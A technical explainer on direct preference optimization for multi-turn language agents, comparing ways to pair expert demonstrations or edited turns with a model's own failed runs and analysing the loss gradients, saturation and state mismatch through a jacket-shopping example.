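# Multi-turn preference pairs that set expert demonstrations or rewritten turns against a model's own failures

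## How the pairs are built

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of outputs, training it to favour the chosen output in each pair over the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a reward model to predict human judgements and then train the language model to score well on it. DPO trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model, so its results depend a good deal on who wrote the two outputs.

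In the original recipe, the language model writes both sides of a pair and a person marks the better one. Agents are language models that work through a task over many turns by calling tools, browsing a website or talking with a user. Their developers often take the chosen side from a human or a stronger model that did the task properly, or have someone correct one of the model's bad turns. The rejected side is the model's own failure. The model then trains on a right answer it might never have found, but that answer may use words the model would rarely write or belong to a situation it would rarely reach.

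### Policy, state and trajectory

The policy is the language model in training, which assigns a probability to each possible next turn. The state is the conversation up to the point where the policy must produce its next turn. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) defines the next state $s_{t+1}$ as the current state $s_t$ followed by the policy's action $a_t$ and the environment's observation $o_t$. A trajectory is one complete episode, consisting of the task, the policy's turns and all the replies from the user, the tools or the environment.

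Suppose a shopping agent is asked to buy a medium waterproof jacket for under $60. It searches for "waterproof jacket medium", opens the first result, and clicks "buy now" on turn 3 without picking a size, so the shop sends the default, a small. An expert given the same task searches for "rain jacket", opens a different product, clicks "medium" on turn 3, and buys on turn 4.

*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) shows a realistic mistake from WebShop, a simulated shopping site, where the agent must buy the "3pc" option of a hair treatment. The agent reasons that the product is already a three-piece set, so it buys on its third action without selecting the option and earns half the possible reward.

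### Supervised fine-tuning and the mask

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations, which are trajectories from a human, a scripted solver or a stronger model. SFT raises the probability of each demonstrated turn in the state where the expert took it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and the sum runs over the expert's turns. In the older imitation learning literature, this is called "behavioural cloning".

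The sum leaves out the task description and the shop's pages. They stay in the input because the policy has to read them, but a mask removes their tokens from the loss. Without the mask, training would also teach the policy to predict product pages, which it never has to write. Song and colleagues implement the mask by checking whether each token belongs to one of the agent's actions. In their format, an action includes the short piece of reasoning before it, so the expert's third turn contributes both the thought about sizes and the click. Including the reasoning matters later because it usually makes up most of the words in a turn, and two writers who would click the same button can word their reasoning very differently.

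### The DPO loss

When SFT ends, the developer freezes a copy of the model as the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ with chosen side $y_w$ and rejected side $y_l$, the loss of Rafailov and colleagues is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

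averaged over all pairs. The quantity $m$ is the margin: how much the chosen side has gained in log-probability since the reference policy, minus how much the rejected side has gained. The function $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near the reference.

The formula comes out of a short derivation. Suppose a developer wants the policy with the highest reward $r$, minus a penalty (with weight $\beta$) for drifting from the reference. The best such policy is

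$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$, the partition function, is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of pairwise choices, puts the chance that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it drops out of the difference, and what remains is $\sigma(\beta m)$.

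Suppose the reference policy gives the expert's turn a log-probability of −60 and the policy's own turn −8. The margin still starts at zero, as it does for every pair, because the policy and the reference are the same model at the first step. If training raises the expert's turn to −55 and lowers the policy's own turn to −11, the changes are +5 and −3, so the margin is 8. The margin is also 8 if the expert's turn falls by 2 and the policy's own turn falls by 10. The loss allows the expert's turn to become less likely in this way, which is called likelihood displacement.

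The log-probability of a multi-turn trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of the policy's turns, with the environment's turns masked as in SFT. The mask introduces no error here, because the shop returns a given page with the same probability whichever model clicked the button. The environment's probabilities therefore cancel in the ratio of $\pi_\theta$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as Shi and colleagues show.

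The partition function is less obliging. When both sides of a pair answer the same state, that state simply takes the place of the prompt and $Z$ cancels as before. Two whole trajectories pass through different states. Song and colleagues treat the whole run as one long response to the task instruction, which leaves a single $Z$ for the instruction. Shi and colleagues hold that DPO's derivation covers only one-turn problems, since $Z$ depends on the current state. Their fix is to penalise drift in how often the policy visits each combination of state and action, which makes $Z$ one constant for all of them. A four-turn run still collects more copies of that constant than a three-turn run, so they also divide by length. The resulting loss gives turn $t$ of a $T$-turn trajectory, counting from zero, the weight

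$$\phi(t,T) = \gamma^t \cdot \frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T}$$

with $\gamma$ a discount factor below 1. These weights shrink as the run goes on. For the failed jacket purchase they approach 1, 2/3 and 1/3 as $\gamma$ nears 1, and the last two are smaller for any lower $\gamma$, so the turn that actually went wrong counts least. Shi and colleagues themselves concede that in general no loss can rigorously optimise the reward in a changing multi-turn environment, and they offer theirs as a good approximation.

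### Four ways to build a pair, and the comparison case

The simplest construction sets the whole expert trajectory against the whole failed trajectory. For the jacket, the margin is the sum over the expert's four turns minus the sum over the agent's three. ETO, an exploration-based method from Song and colleagues, works this way. The agent attempts each training task once, and the developer prefers the run with the higher final reward and discards ties. This takes little expert effort because the demonstrations already exist from SFT. But *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) notes that every action in a trajectory gets the same supervision whatever it contributed, and Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, note that one mistake in a long chain penalises the whole output. The agent's search on turn 1 was good, but the loss lowers its probability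 along with the purchase's. Song and colleagues list as a limitation that their pairing in effect assumes the agent goes wrong from the beginning.

*Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) builds a narrower pair, which compares single turns at a state from the demonstration. The developer cuts the expert's run just before turn 3, when the expert's chosen jacket is on the screen, and lets the policy write one turn. If it writes "buy now", that becomes the rejected side and the expert's click on "medium" becomes the chosen side. If it also clicks "medium", there is no pair. This method needs no working shop, since the policy's turn never runs. But its definition of error is crude. A valid action that differs from the expert's in its tool or its arguments can serve as the rejected side, so sensibly opening the size chart first could count as a mistake. Song and colleagues also tried a step-level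 variant, which lets the policy continue to the end from that point and uses the final reward to judge the turn.

The expert can instead act from a state the policy reached. The developer takes a failed run, finds the turn that spoiled it, and asks the expert what to do at that point, given the agent's own search and product page. The expert clicks "medium", which becomes the chosen side, and the agent's "buy now" becomes the rejected side. Critical Step Optimization (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026, *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*) builds its pairs this way and keeps an expert turn only if the policy itself can finish the task from there. The bad turn is easy to find in the jacket example, but it would be harder if the agent had opened a product on turn 2 that doesn't come in medium, because the mistake would only show up later.

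An editor can also leave most of the failed turn unchanged. Suppose the agent's turn 3 reads "The jacket is waterproof and costs 42 dollars. That is within budget, so I will buy it", followed by the click on "buy now". The edited version reads "The jacket is waterproof and costs 42 dollars. That is within budget, but I have not picked a size, so I will choose medium", followed by the click on "medium". The log-probabilities of the shared opening words cancel exactly in the margin, because the same tokens follow the same state on both sides. The loss therefore depends only on the text from the first changed word onward. (Words that reappear after the change do not cancel, since they follow different text.) *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) writes out this loss, with an editor's replacement span as the chosen side and the model's original span as the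 rejected side, both at the point of failure. It trains with ordinary cross-entropy on the edits, though, and leaves the comparison with DPO to future work.

All of these methods can be compared with self-sampled pairs, where the policy writes both sides. If the shopping agent runs ten times with some randomness, it might pick the size twice. A successful run and a failed run then make a pair, either whole or cut at the point where they diverge. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) cuts failed and successful runs of the same task this way, with at most five pairs per task and 161 in total. Such small yields are one reason developers look elsewhere for the chosen side.

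### Who supplies the chosen side, and why

Song and colleagues took demonstrations from all the usual sources: human annotators, a language model and a search program. WebShop and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, come with some human-annotated trajectories. For WebShop, the team also had GPT-4 attempt the shopping tasks and kept the runs that earned a reward above 0.7. ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, provides a heuristic search program that finds correct action sequences but gives no reasons for them, so GPT-4 wrote the reasoning afterwards. Li and colleagues used replacement turns from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

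The main argument for outside help is that on a hard task the policy may have no successful run to choose, and an expert demonstration supplies one. Song and colleagues found that untuned Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 0.0 on ALFWorld, where the reward is either success or failure. A self-sampled pair needs at least one run that went better than another, and a policy that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will produce a success in about 1% of tasks with ten tries at each.

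The argument is somewhat weaker after SFT. Once tuned on the demonstrations, the same Llama model succeeded on 60.0% of the ALFWorld test tasks in familiar settings and 67.2% in unfamiliar ones. DPO normally starts from the tuned model, which already produces plenty of successes of its own. Successes are then scarce only on the tasks it still fails every time, though those may well be the tasks a developer cares about most.

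The other argument for using a better writer for the chosen responses is quality. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds, in theory and in experiments on several tasks, that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and much less on the quality of the rejected ones. This suggests that a better writer would help, but training on another writer's response is different from training on one the policy produced itself, even if a judge would give both the same grade.

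### Text mismatch and state mismatch

A chosen side from an outside source can be foreign to the policy in two ways. One is text mismatch, where the chosen turn has wording or reasoning that the policy would rarely produce. On the same product page, an expert model might write "Variant selection must precede checkout; choosing M", where the shopping agent would write "I should pick the medium option first". Both make the same correct click, but the policy gives the expert's sentence a tiny probability. Chen and Yuille worry about a related problem with action format, because the same tool call can be written in several notations and the DPO loss can't distinguish a better decision from a different notation.

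State mismatch means that the chosen turn responds to a state the policy would rarely reach by its own actions. For example, an expert clicks "medium" on a jacket page that the policy would never have opened, after a search it would never have typed. The policy might learn the right action for that page and still not take it on its own, because it wouldn't reach the page.

In language agents, the first problem contributes to the second. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) notes that an agent's earlier output, including its reasoning, is part of the input for its next action. So even if the expert had opened the same jacket, the state at turn 3 would contain two turns of the expert's text instead of the agent's.

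| Construction | Text mismatch | State mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Whole expert trajectory against whole failed trajectory | On every chosen turn | On every chosen turn after the first |
| Expert's turn against policy's turn at a demonstration state | On the chosen turn | On both sides, except at turn 1 |
| Expert's replacement at the failed turn of the policy's run | On the chosen turn | None at that turn |
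| Edited version of the failed turn | Small, from the edit onward | None at that turn |
| Self-sampled pair | None | None while the policy stays near the copy that produced the runs |

In the whole-trajectory pairs in the first row, the rejected turns occur at states that the policy reaches, so the loss pushes it away from "buy now" on its own product page. However, the loss pushes it toward "medium" only on the expert's page, and the policy may not generalise from that page to its own. Having an expert replace the failed turn avoids this problem because both pushes happen at the same state, but the expert's prose is a weakness of this method.

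SFT reduces both mismatches. When preference data comes from a model the developer cannot access, Rafailov and colleagues first fit the reference policy to the chosen responses and then run DPO. An agent developer who runs SFT on the demonstrations and reuses them as chosen sides does much the same. How well this works depends on how closely the smaller model can learn to write and act like its teacher, and a model that starts at 0.0 on ALFWorld is far from doing so.

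Self-sampled pairs can also differ from what the agent sees in deployment. In the first version of *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, the training pairs used a bare system prompt, while the deployed agent had a longer one that included planning information, so every training state differed from the real ones. The agent's reward fell in live runs, and the second version added the planning prompt to the training data. The paper reports only that the drop coincided with the mismatch, so the mismatch is only a suspected cause.

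### Compounding errors and DAgger

Imitation learning ran into state mismatch long before language models did. A policy that copies an expert trains only on states the expert visits, so one mistake can take it to a state it hasn't trained on, where it is likely to make another. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that, in the worst case, a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's states can make up to $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps of its own. With a 1% error rate and ten steps, that is one mistake per episode, compared with 0.1 if errors merely added up. The paper proposes DAgger (dataset aggregation), which trains a policy on expert runs, lets it act, asks the expert for the right action at every state the policy visited, adds these labels to the data, and repeats the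 process from training onwards. The policy's extra loss then grows as $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error on states the policy itself visits and $u$ is the most loss a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. $u$ is small when the expert can recover quickly, but when a mistake ruins most of what follows, as buying the wrong jacket can, $u$ can grow with $T$ and the advantage disappears.

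Putting an expert's turn, or an edit, into the policy's own failed run applies DAgger's idea and adds a rejected side. Other work applies the idea to language agents without DPO. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* has the student model start a task and the expert finish it, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) uses the same split as one of its sampling options. *LLM4Cov* (2026), which trains agents to write tests for hardware designs, cites earlier work on web agents that found off-policy bias to be a central failure of SFT on expert trajectories. Off-policy bias here means training on states from the expert rather than the student.

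*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) doubts that DAgger transfers easily to language agents. It argues that in robot steering, someone can judge an action immediately and the expert is reliable, but a language agent's action often turns out right or wrong only after later tool feedback or at the end of the task, and the teacher model makes mistakes too. Its method therefore identifies the error only from the full trajectory and filters out the teacher's mistakes. Both problems also apply to preference pairs, where they probably do more harm, because a DPO update on a bad pair makes the wrong turn more likely and may also make a good one less likely, whereas a bad label in DAgger only adds one wrong example to imitate.

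## Mathematical analysis of a chosen side the policy would rarely write

The gradient of the DPO loss sets the size and direction of each policy update. Researchers disagree about what this gradient does when the policy would rarely write the chosen text, and a few lines of algebra resolve much of the disagreement.

### The gradient and its weight at the start

For one pair the loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$, and its derivative with respect to the margin $m$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The reference policy never changes during training, so its log-probabilities are constants and only the policy's own terms contribute to the gradient of the margin. Multiplying the two derivatives gives the formula of Rafailov and colleagues:

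$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training steps go against the gradient, so the bracket raises the probability of the chosen side and lowers that of the rejected side. The gradient weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is close to 1 when the policy has moved the wrong way on a pair and close to 0 when the margin is already large. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

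Every pair starts with a margin of zero, so its weight at the first step is $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ regardless of the probability of the chosen text. An expert turn with log-probability −10 and one with log-probability −300 start with the same weight.

The unlikely wording does affect the bracket. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, which the softmax function turns into a probability. If a token has probability $p$, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1-p$. This gradient is 0.01 for a token the policy gave a 99% probability and 0.999 for one it gave 0.1%. In the shopping example, "Variant selection must precede checkout" contains many unlikely tokens, while the click on "medium" may contain only one or two, so most of the early gradient on the expert's turn teaches the policy the expert's phrasing.

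### A worked example

This example uses $\beta = 0.1$ and a pair of whole trajectories. The reference policy gives the expert's trajectory a log-probability of −300 and the policy's own failed trajectory −60. The table shows the start of training and two possible outcomes.

| | Expert trajectory | Policy's failure | Margin $m$ | Scaled margin $\beta m$ | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
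| Start | −300 | −60 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Expert up, failure down | −270 | −90 | 60 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Both down | −310 | −130 | 60 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

In the middle row the gradient weight is about 200 times smaller than at the start, so the pair has almost stopped contributing, although the policy is still far from writing anything like the expert's text. The expert's trajectory remains less likely than the failure by a factor of $e^{180}$, or roughly $10^{78}$. The two would be equally likely only at a margin of 240, where the weight would be about $4 \times 10^{-11}$. This early saturation occurs because the margin measures only change since the reference policy, so the loss has no term for the original gap.

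How early the weight shrinks depends heavily on $\beta$. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* gives 0.03 to 0.1 as the usual range. At 0.03, the same margin of 60 leaves a weight of 0.14, which is still substantial. Chen and Yuille use 0.008, which would make the weight 0.38 even before the length correction they add.

Saturation is also less damaging than the factor of $10^{78}$ makes it look, because an agent doesn't need to reproduce one expert trajectory word for word. It needs a high total probability across the many trajectories that buy the right jacket. If the policy learns to choose a size but words the choice differently, the expert's exact text can remain very improbable. However, training pushes hardest on phrasing, so changes in phrasing may saturate the margin before the policy learns to choose a size.

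The bottom row has the same loss and weight as the middle row, although the expert's trajectory has become about 22,000 times less likely than it was. Probabilities must sum to one, so the probability both texts lost has gone to text on neither side of the pair, and that text may be better or worse than either. Several teams have observed this kind of likelihood displacement in real training runs.

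The gradient also gives the condition for a fall at the very first step. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small step of size $\eta$ on this one pair changes the chosen side's log-probability by approximately

$$\frac{\eta\beta}{2}\left(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\right)$$

The chosen side's probability falls only if the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. That requires the rejected side to have the larger gradient and the two gradients to point in similar directions. Expert prose that the policy would rarely write usually has a large gradient because so many of its tokens are surprising, which makes a fall at the first step less likely. An edited turn shares most of its words with the failure, so their gradients overlap much more.

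### Log-probability per token

Total log-probability is a sum over tokens, so long texts have low totals whoever wrote them. Suppose the expert's trajectory has 400 tokens and a total of −300, while the failure has 40 tokens and a total of −60. The expert's text then averages −0.75 per token, a typical token probability of 47%, and the failure averages −1.5, or 22%. Per token, the policy assigns higher probability to the expert's text than to its own failure. If the expert's trajectory had only 100 tokens, the same total would average −3 per token, or 5%, which would indicate a real mismatch between the expert's text and the policy. The total alone can't distinguish these cases. The average can also mislead, because a few extremely unlikely tokens can account for most of a low score.

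Length also affects saturation. A gain of 30 spread over 400 tokens makes each token about 8% more likely, which will seldom change what the policy writes. A 20-token turn would have to change far more per token to gain 30. Pairs of whole trajectories can therefore saturate after small changes to every turn, whereas pairs of short turns saturate only after the policy changes noticeably.

Chen and Yuille correct for this by dividing $\beta$ by the square root of the longer side's token count, so that long actions do not dominate short ones merely because they have more tokens. If the longer side has 400 tokens, the divisor is 20. With $\beta = 0.1$, the scaled margin in the example would fall from 6 to 0.3, and the weight would rise from 0.0025 to 0.43.

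### The claim that off-policy text makes the gradient vanish

In *P²-DPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study models that answer questions about images and sometimes describe things that aren't there. The usual remedy is to have a person or a stronger model correct the answer, then train on the correction as the chosen side. Zhang and colleagues argue that DPO hardly learns from the correction when the reference policy would almost never produce it.

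They argue that the chosen side's share of the scaled margin, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w))$, goes to infinity as the reference probability in the denominator approaches zero. The gradient weight then goes to zero, which cancels the update for the samples the model could learn the most from.

When training starts, the policy is a copy of the reference. If the reference gives a correction a probability of $e^{-300}$, so does the policy, and the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's is 1. Shrinking the denominator while holding the numerator fixed is therefore a mistake. The ratio can become enormous only after training has made the correction enormously more likely, so by the time the gradient fades, it has already raised the correction's probability.

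Zhang and colleagues also argue that DPO can never teach a response to which the reference policy assigns zero probability, because the penalty for drifting from the reference would be infinite. This is true when the probability is exactly zero, but softmax gives every token a positive probability when the logits are finite, so a language model's reference policy assigns no response zero probability in ordinary use.

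A weaker version of their argument holds. Under the formula for the best policy, the log-odds between two texts can shift by at most the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$. If people prefer the expert's text 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model puts that difference at $\log 9 \approx 2.2$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the shift is 22. That closes less than a tenth of the example's gap of 240, and a 99% preference would close only 46. So a moderate preference for very unlikely text leaves it very unlikely even if training reaches the true optimum, and the gradient weight shrinks during training.

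Zhang and colleagues avoid outside text by having the model write both sides. For one kind of pair, the model writes the chosen answer from the image plus an enlarged crop of the important region, and the rejected answer from the image with that region partly erased. They keep a pair only if both answers have low perplexity (a per-token measure of how surprising a text is) and the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model falls within a set range. The trained models outperformed strong baselines that used human feedback, but the pairs also targeted visual errors directly, so the result can't show how much of the advantage came from keeping the text on-policy.

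### Proposition 1 and the first step as imitation

In Proposition 1, Chen and Yuille show what the policy learns from the gradient at the first step of training when the expert writes the chosen turn and the policy writes the rejected one.

They fix one state $s$ from a demonstration and treat the possible actions there as a finite list, each with its own logit. Let $q$ be the expert's distribution over actions and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the policy's distribution at the start. Each pair takes its chosen action $a^+$ from $q$ and its rejected action $a^-$ independently from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The proposition concerns the average gradient with respect to the logits $z$:

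$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_{\text{ref}} - q), \qquad \nabla_z \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \pi_{\text{ref}} - q$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. Both actions answer the same state, so the softmax normaliser is the same for both and cancels. The margin is the change in the chosen action's logit minus the change in the rejected action's logit, and its gradient is $e_{a^+} - e_{a^-}$, where $e_a$ is the vector with a 1 at action $a$ and 0 elsewhere.
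2. The margin is zero at the start, so the weight is one half and a single pair has gradient $-\frac{\beta}{2}(e_{a^+} - e_{a^-})$.
3. The average of $e_{a^+}$ over the expert's choices is $q$, and the average of $e_{a^-}$ over the policy's samples is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Substituting these gives the DPO formula. For SFT, the gradient of $-\log \text{softmax}(z)_{a^+}$ is $\pi_{\text{ref}} - e_{a^+}$, whose average is $\pi_{\text{ref}} - q$.

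Suppose that on the jacket page the policy clicks "buy now" 80% of the time, "medium" 15% and "size chart" 5%, and the expert always clicks "medium". SFT raises the logit for "medium" in proportion to 0.85 and lowers those for "buy now" and "size chart" in proportion to 0.80 and 0.05. The average DPO step makes the same changes, multiplied by $\beta/2$. SFT already lowers each alternative in proportion to how often the policy picks it, so sampling rejected actions from the policy only repeats this effect on average.

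The result doesn't depend on treating actions as items in a list. For any text that a model samples from itself, the average gradient of the log-probability is zero:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The rejected side therefore contributes nothing to the first step on average, leaving $\beta/2$ times the SFT gradient. This holds for the network's real parameters, and for whole trajectories as well as single actions, provided nobody selects among the policy's samples.

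Chen and Yuille add an SFT anchor, a supervised term on the expert's action with weight $\lambda$, which makes the combined first step $(\lambda + \beta/2)(\pi_{\text{ref}} - q)$. They use the proposition to show that the anchor and the preference loss don't work against each other. But with their settings of $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.008$, the preference term contributes only 0.004 of a total of 0.504, so by this formula the first step is more than 99% SFT.

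Chen and Yuille's procedure departs from the proposition by selecting its rejected actions. It samples four candidates from the policy, discards those that match the expert's action or don't parse, and rejects the most likely one that remains. Chen and Yuille prove that the resulting step still reduces the distance to the expert's distribution when the expert's action is fixed, but it no longer points in exactly the same direction as the SFT step. The selection also concentrates training on the remaining errors. Once the policy clicks "medium" 95% of the time, a single sample contains a mistake in 5% of cases, while four samples contain at least one in 19%. This may explain how such a small term can help a policy that has already learned most of what SFT can teach, and Chen and Yuille report better results than with SFT alone.

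Keeping only failed samples changes the first step in another way. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a task. The gradient of the policy's log-probability averages to zero over its own samples, so the averages over failures and successes cancel when weighted by how often each occurs. Lowering the probability of failures therefore has the same effect at the first step as raising the probability of the policy's own successes with weight $p/(1-p)$. At a 60% success rate that weight is 1.5, compared with 1 for the expert's trajectory, so the pair trains the policy to repeat its own successes as well as to imitate the expert, even though those successes never appear in the data. On tasks the policy always fails, which are the main reason to bring in an expert, the weight is zero and the first step is pure imitation.

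*What Matters in Data for DPO?* extends the comparison past the first step by keeping the chosen responses fixed and sampling new rejected responses from the current policy throughout training. It shows that for small $\beta$, the gradient is approximately that of the SFT loss plus a mild penalty for drifting from the reference, all multiplied by $\beta/2$. In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model on single-turn prompts from two datasets, DPO finished slightly ahead of continued SFT in nine of ten benchmark comparisons, and the largest difference was 1.8 points. The similar results support the theory, but single-turn chat leaves out the state mismatch that agents face.

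### SPIN and its fixed point

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which Zixiang Chen and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a model on pairs of this type. A model that has been through SFT answers the prompts in the SFT dataset. In each pair, the human answer is the chosen side and the model's answer is the rejected side. The model trains on these pairs with its current version as the reference, then writes new answers, and the process repeats.

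The process comes to rest when the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones. A theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* makes this easy to see. Suppose the chosen responses follow a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently follow $\pi_l$. If the policy can represent any distribution, the one that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

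In SPIN, the current policy is both $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A round leaves it unchanged only if $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is the same for every response, and since both distributions sum to one, that ratio must be 1. The demonstrator's distribution, $\pi_w$, is therefore the only fixed point. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives this distribution after a single round.

With a smaller $\beta$, the optimal policy overshoots the expert. If the expert opens the size chart in 60% of cases and the policy does so in 50%, the odds ratio is 1.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises this ratio to the tenth power, and the optimal policy opens the chart 98% of the time. Actual training stops far short of this optimum, and its early steps resemble SFT. But long training on such pairs would tend to exaggerate any differences between the expert's text and the policy's, including differences in phrasing.

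These pairs therefore largely teach imitation, since SPIN's fixed point is the same distribution that SFT aims for. The labels record who wrote each response, not which one was better. If the policy has learned to check customer reviews before buying and the demonstrator never does, SPIN trains the habit away. ETO, the method of Song and colleagues that sets expert runs against the agent's own, partly avoids this problem because the environment's final reward, rather than authorship, decides which run is preferred.

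### Pairs the expert always wins

When people judge two responses, they usually disagree to some extent. If a fraction $p$ of them prefer $y_w$, the average loss for the pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(\beta m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\beta m)$$

and the best margin satisfies $\beta m = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. For $p = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is a margin of 22. For $p = 0.99$ it is 46, and for $p = 0.999$ it is 69. As $p$ reaches 1 the second term disappears, and the loss keeps decreasing however large the margin becomes, so there is no best margin at all.

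Azar and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 for pairs in which one side always wins. Pairs of demonstrations and failures meet this condition because the dataset contains each pair once, with the expert as the winner. In the original derivation, $\beta$ balances reward against drift from the reference. On these pairs, every positive $\beta$ leads toward the same limit, in which the rejected text has a probability of zero, so $\beta$ no longer determines where training ends. The margin in practice depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

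This is compatible with early saturation, because the weight becomes very small without ever reaching zero, so the margin keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If each unit of push keeps about the same effect, every tenfold increase in training time adds about $2.3/\beta$ to the margin, or 23 at $\beta = 0.1$. The Adam optimiser can speed up this growth because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. When all the pairs in a dataset saturate together, Adam offsets some of the shrinkage in the gradients, and the policy keeps changing.

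A log-probability can't exceed zero, so the expert's trajectory in the example can gain at most 300, while the failure's log-probability can fall without limit. A chosen side that the policy wrote itself, starting at −60, can gain at most 60. Once the chosen side reaches its limit, any further margin comes from lowering the log-probability of the rejected text.

Self-sampled pairs can also have no finite best margin. If a program checks whether the agent bought the right jacket, a successful run always beats a failed one. But the policy can enlarge the margin in different ways for the two kinds of pairs. In a set of expert pairs, the same quirks of wording separate the two sides of every pair, so the policy can raise all the margins at once by sounding more like the expert. The same model writes both sides of a self-sampled pair, and the more reliable differences between them are the decisions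 that led to success or failure.

### Analyses that sample both sides from the reference policy

Many favourable results about DPO assume pairs of that second kind. *GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves one that seems at first to apply to corrected turns. Its method, guided pivotal optimization, looks for the critical step in a chain of reasoning, samples new continuations from it, and trains on the better and worse ones. To find that step, it estimates the advantage $A$, which is how much each step changes the chance of a correct final answer.

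Their Theorem 5.3 considers a simplified version of the method with a preference pair at every step. It states that DPO then has the same solution as advantage-weighted reinforcement learning, in which each step the policy takes counts in proportion to $e^{A/\beta}$. The proof substitutes the advantage for the reward in the formula for the best policy, which gives

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{A/\beta}$$

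where $a$ is the next step of reasoning and $s$ is the problem together with the steps already written.

The theorem assumes three things: the reference policy generated the earlier steps, it also generated both continuations, and the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with the advantage as the reward, so the worse continuation is sometimes preferred. An expert's correction to the policy's own failed run meets only the first condition, and a pair that starts from a demonstration state meets none of them.

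When one policy writes both continuations, wording that has no effect on success is equally common among winners and losers, so it cancels and only the advantage remains. When an expert writes the chosen side, the implicit reward is $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, which measures how much more typical a text is of the expert than of the rejected side. An expert phrase such as "Variant selection must precede checkout" would score very highly whether or not it helped complete a purchase.

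The same formula also limits what self-sampled pairs can do. On a task that either succeeds or fails, the advantage is at most 1, so with $\beta = 0.1$ no step can become more than $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times more likely relative to a step with zero advantage. A correct turn with a probability of one in a million could reach only about 2%, and the policy would first have to sample it at least once. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* proves, for an idealised policy, that DPO leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if the response never appears in the data. An expert can put the turn into the data from the start, but the theorem then no longer guarantees that training will favour the turn for its effect on the outcome.

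DPO can go wrong even when its usual assumptions about the data hold. In *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) sample both sides from the reference policy, use Bradley-Terry preferences and allow unlimited data. They drop only the assumption that the policy can represent every distribution, which no real network satisfies. DPO then finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the policy can express, with closeness weighted by how often each comparison appears in the data.

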